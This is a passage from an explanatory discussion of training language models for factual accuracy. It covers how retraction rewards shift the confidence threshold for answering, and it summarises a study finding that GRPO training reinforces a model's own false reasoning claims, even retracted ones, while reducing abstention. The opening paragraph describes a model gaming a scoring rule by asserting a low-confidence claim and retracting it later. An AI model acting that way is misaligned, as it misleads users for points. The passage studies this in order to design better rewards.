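This is positive when p is above about one sixth, compared with one half without retraction. A model with 40% confidence in its answer would therefore gain by naming Elling's prize and retracting the claim later if it seems wrong. Deducting half a point for every retraction would bring the threshold back to about 0.47. Deducting a full point would remove any reason to retract, because a withdrawn falsehood would lose as many points as one left standing.

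Training can also reinforce a model's own false claims. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO on knowledge questions, rewarding only the final answer. They took false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question. After the training step that rewarded a false statement, the models chose it 4.8 percentage points more often on average, versus 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training data.

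Retracting the statement made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the increase was 3.8 points for false statements the model had retracted and 3.9 points for those it had not. When the options included "None of the above", the models chose it 7.2 points less often after the training step, so they became less likely to abstain on the facts they had invented.

The effect concerns reasoning that did not count toward the reward, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model would write in a biography. But GRPO would similarly reinforce a visible paragraph, including the sentence that the model withdraws. Excluding that sentence from the update, as *Backtracking for Safety* does with harmful passages, might prevent this.
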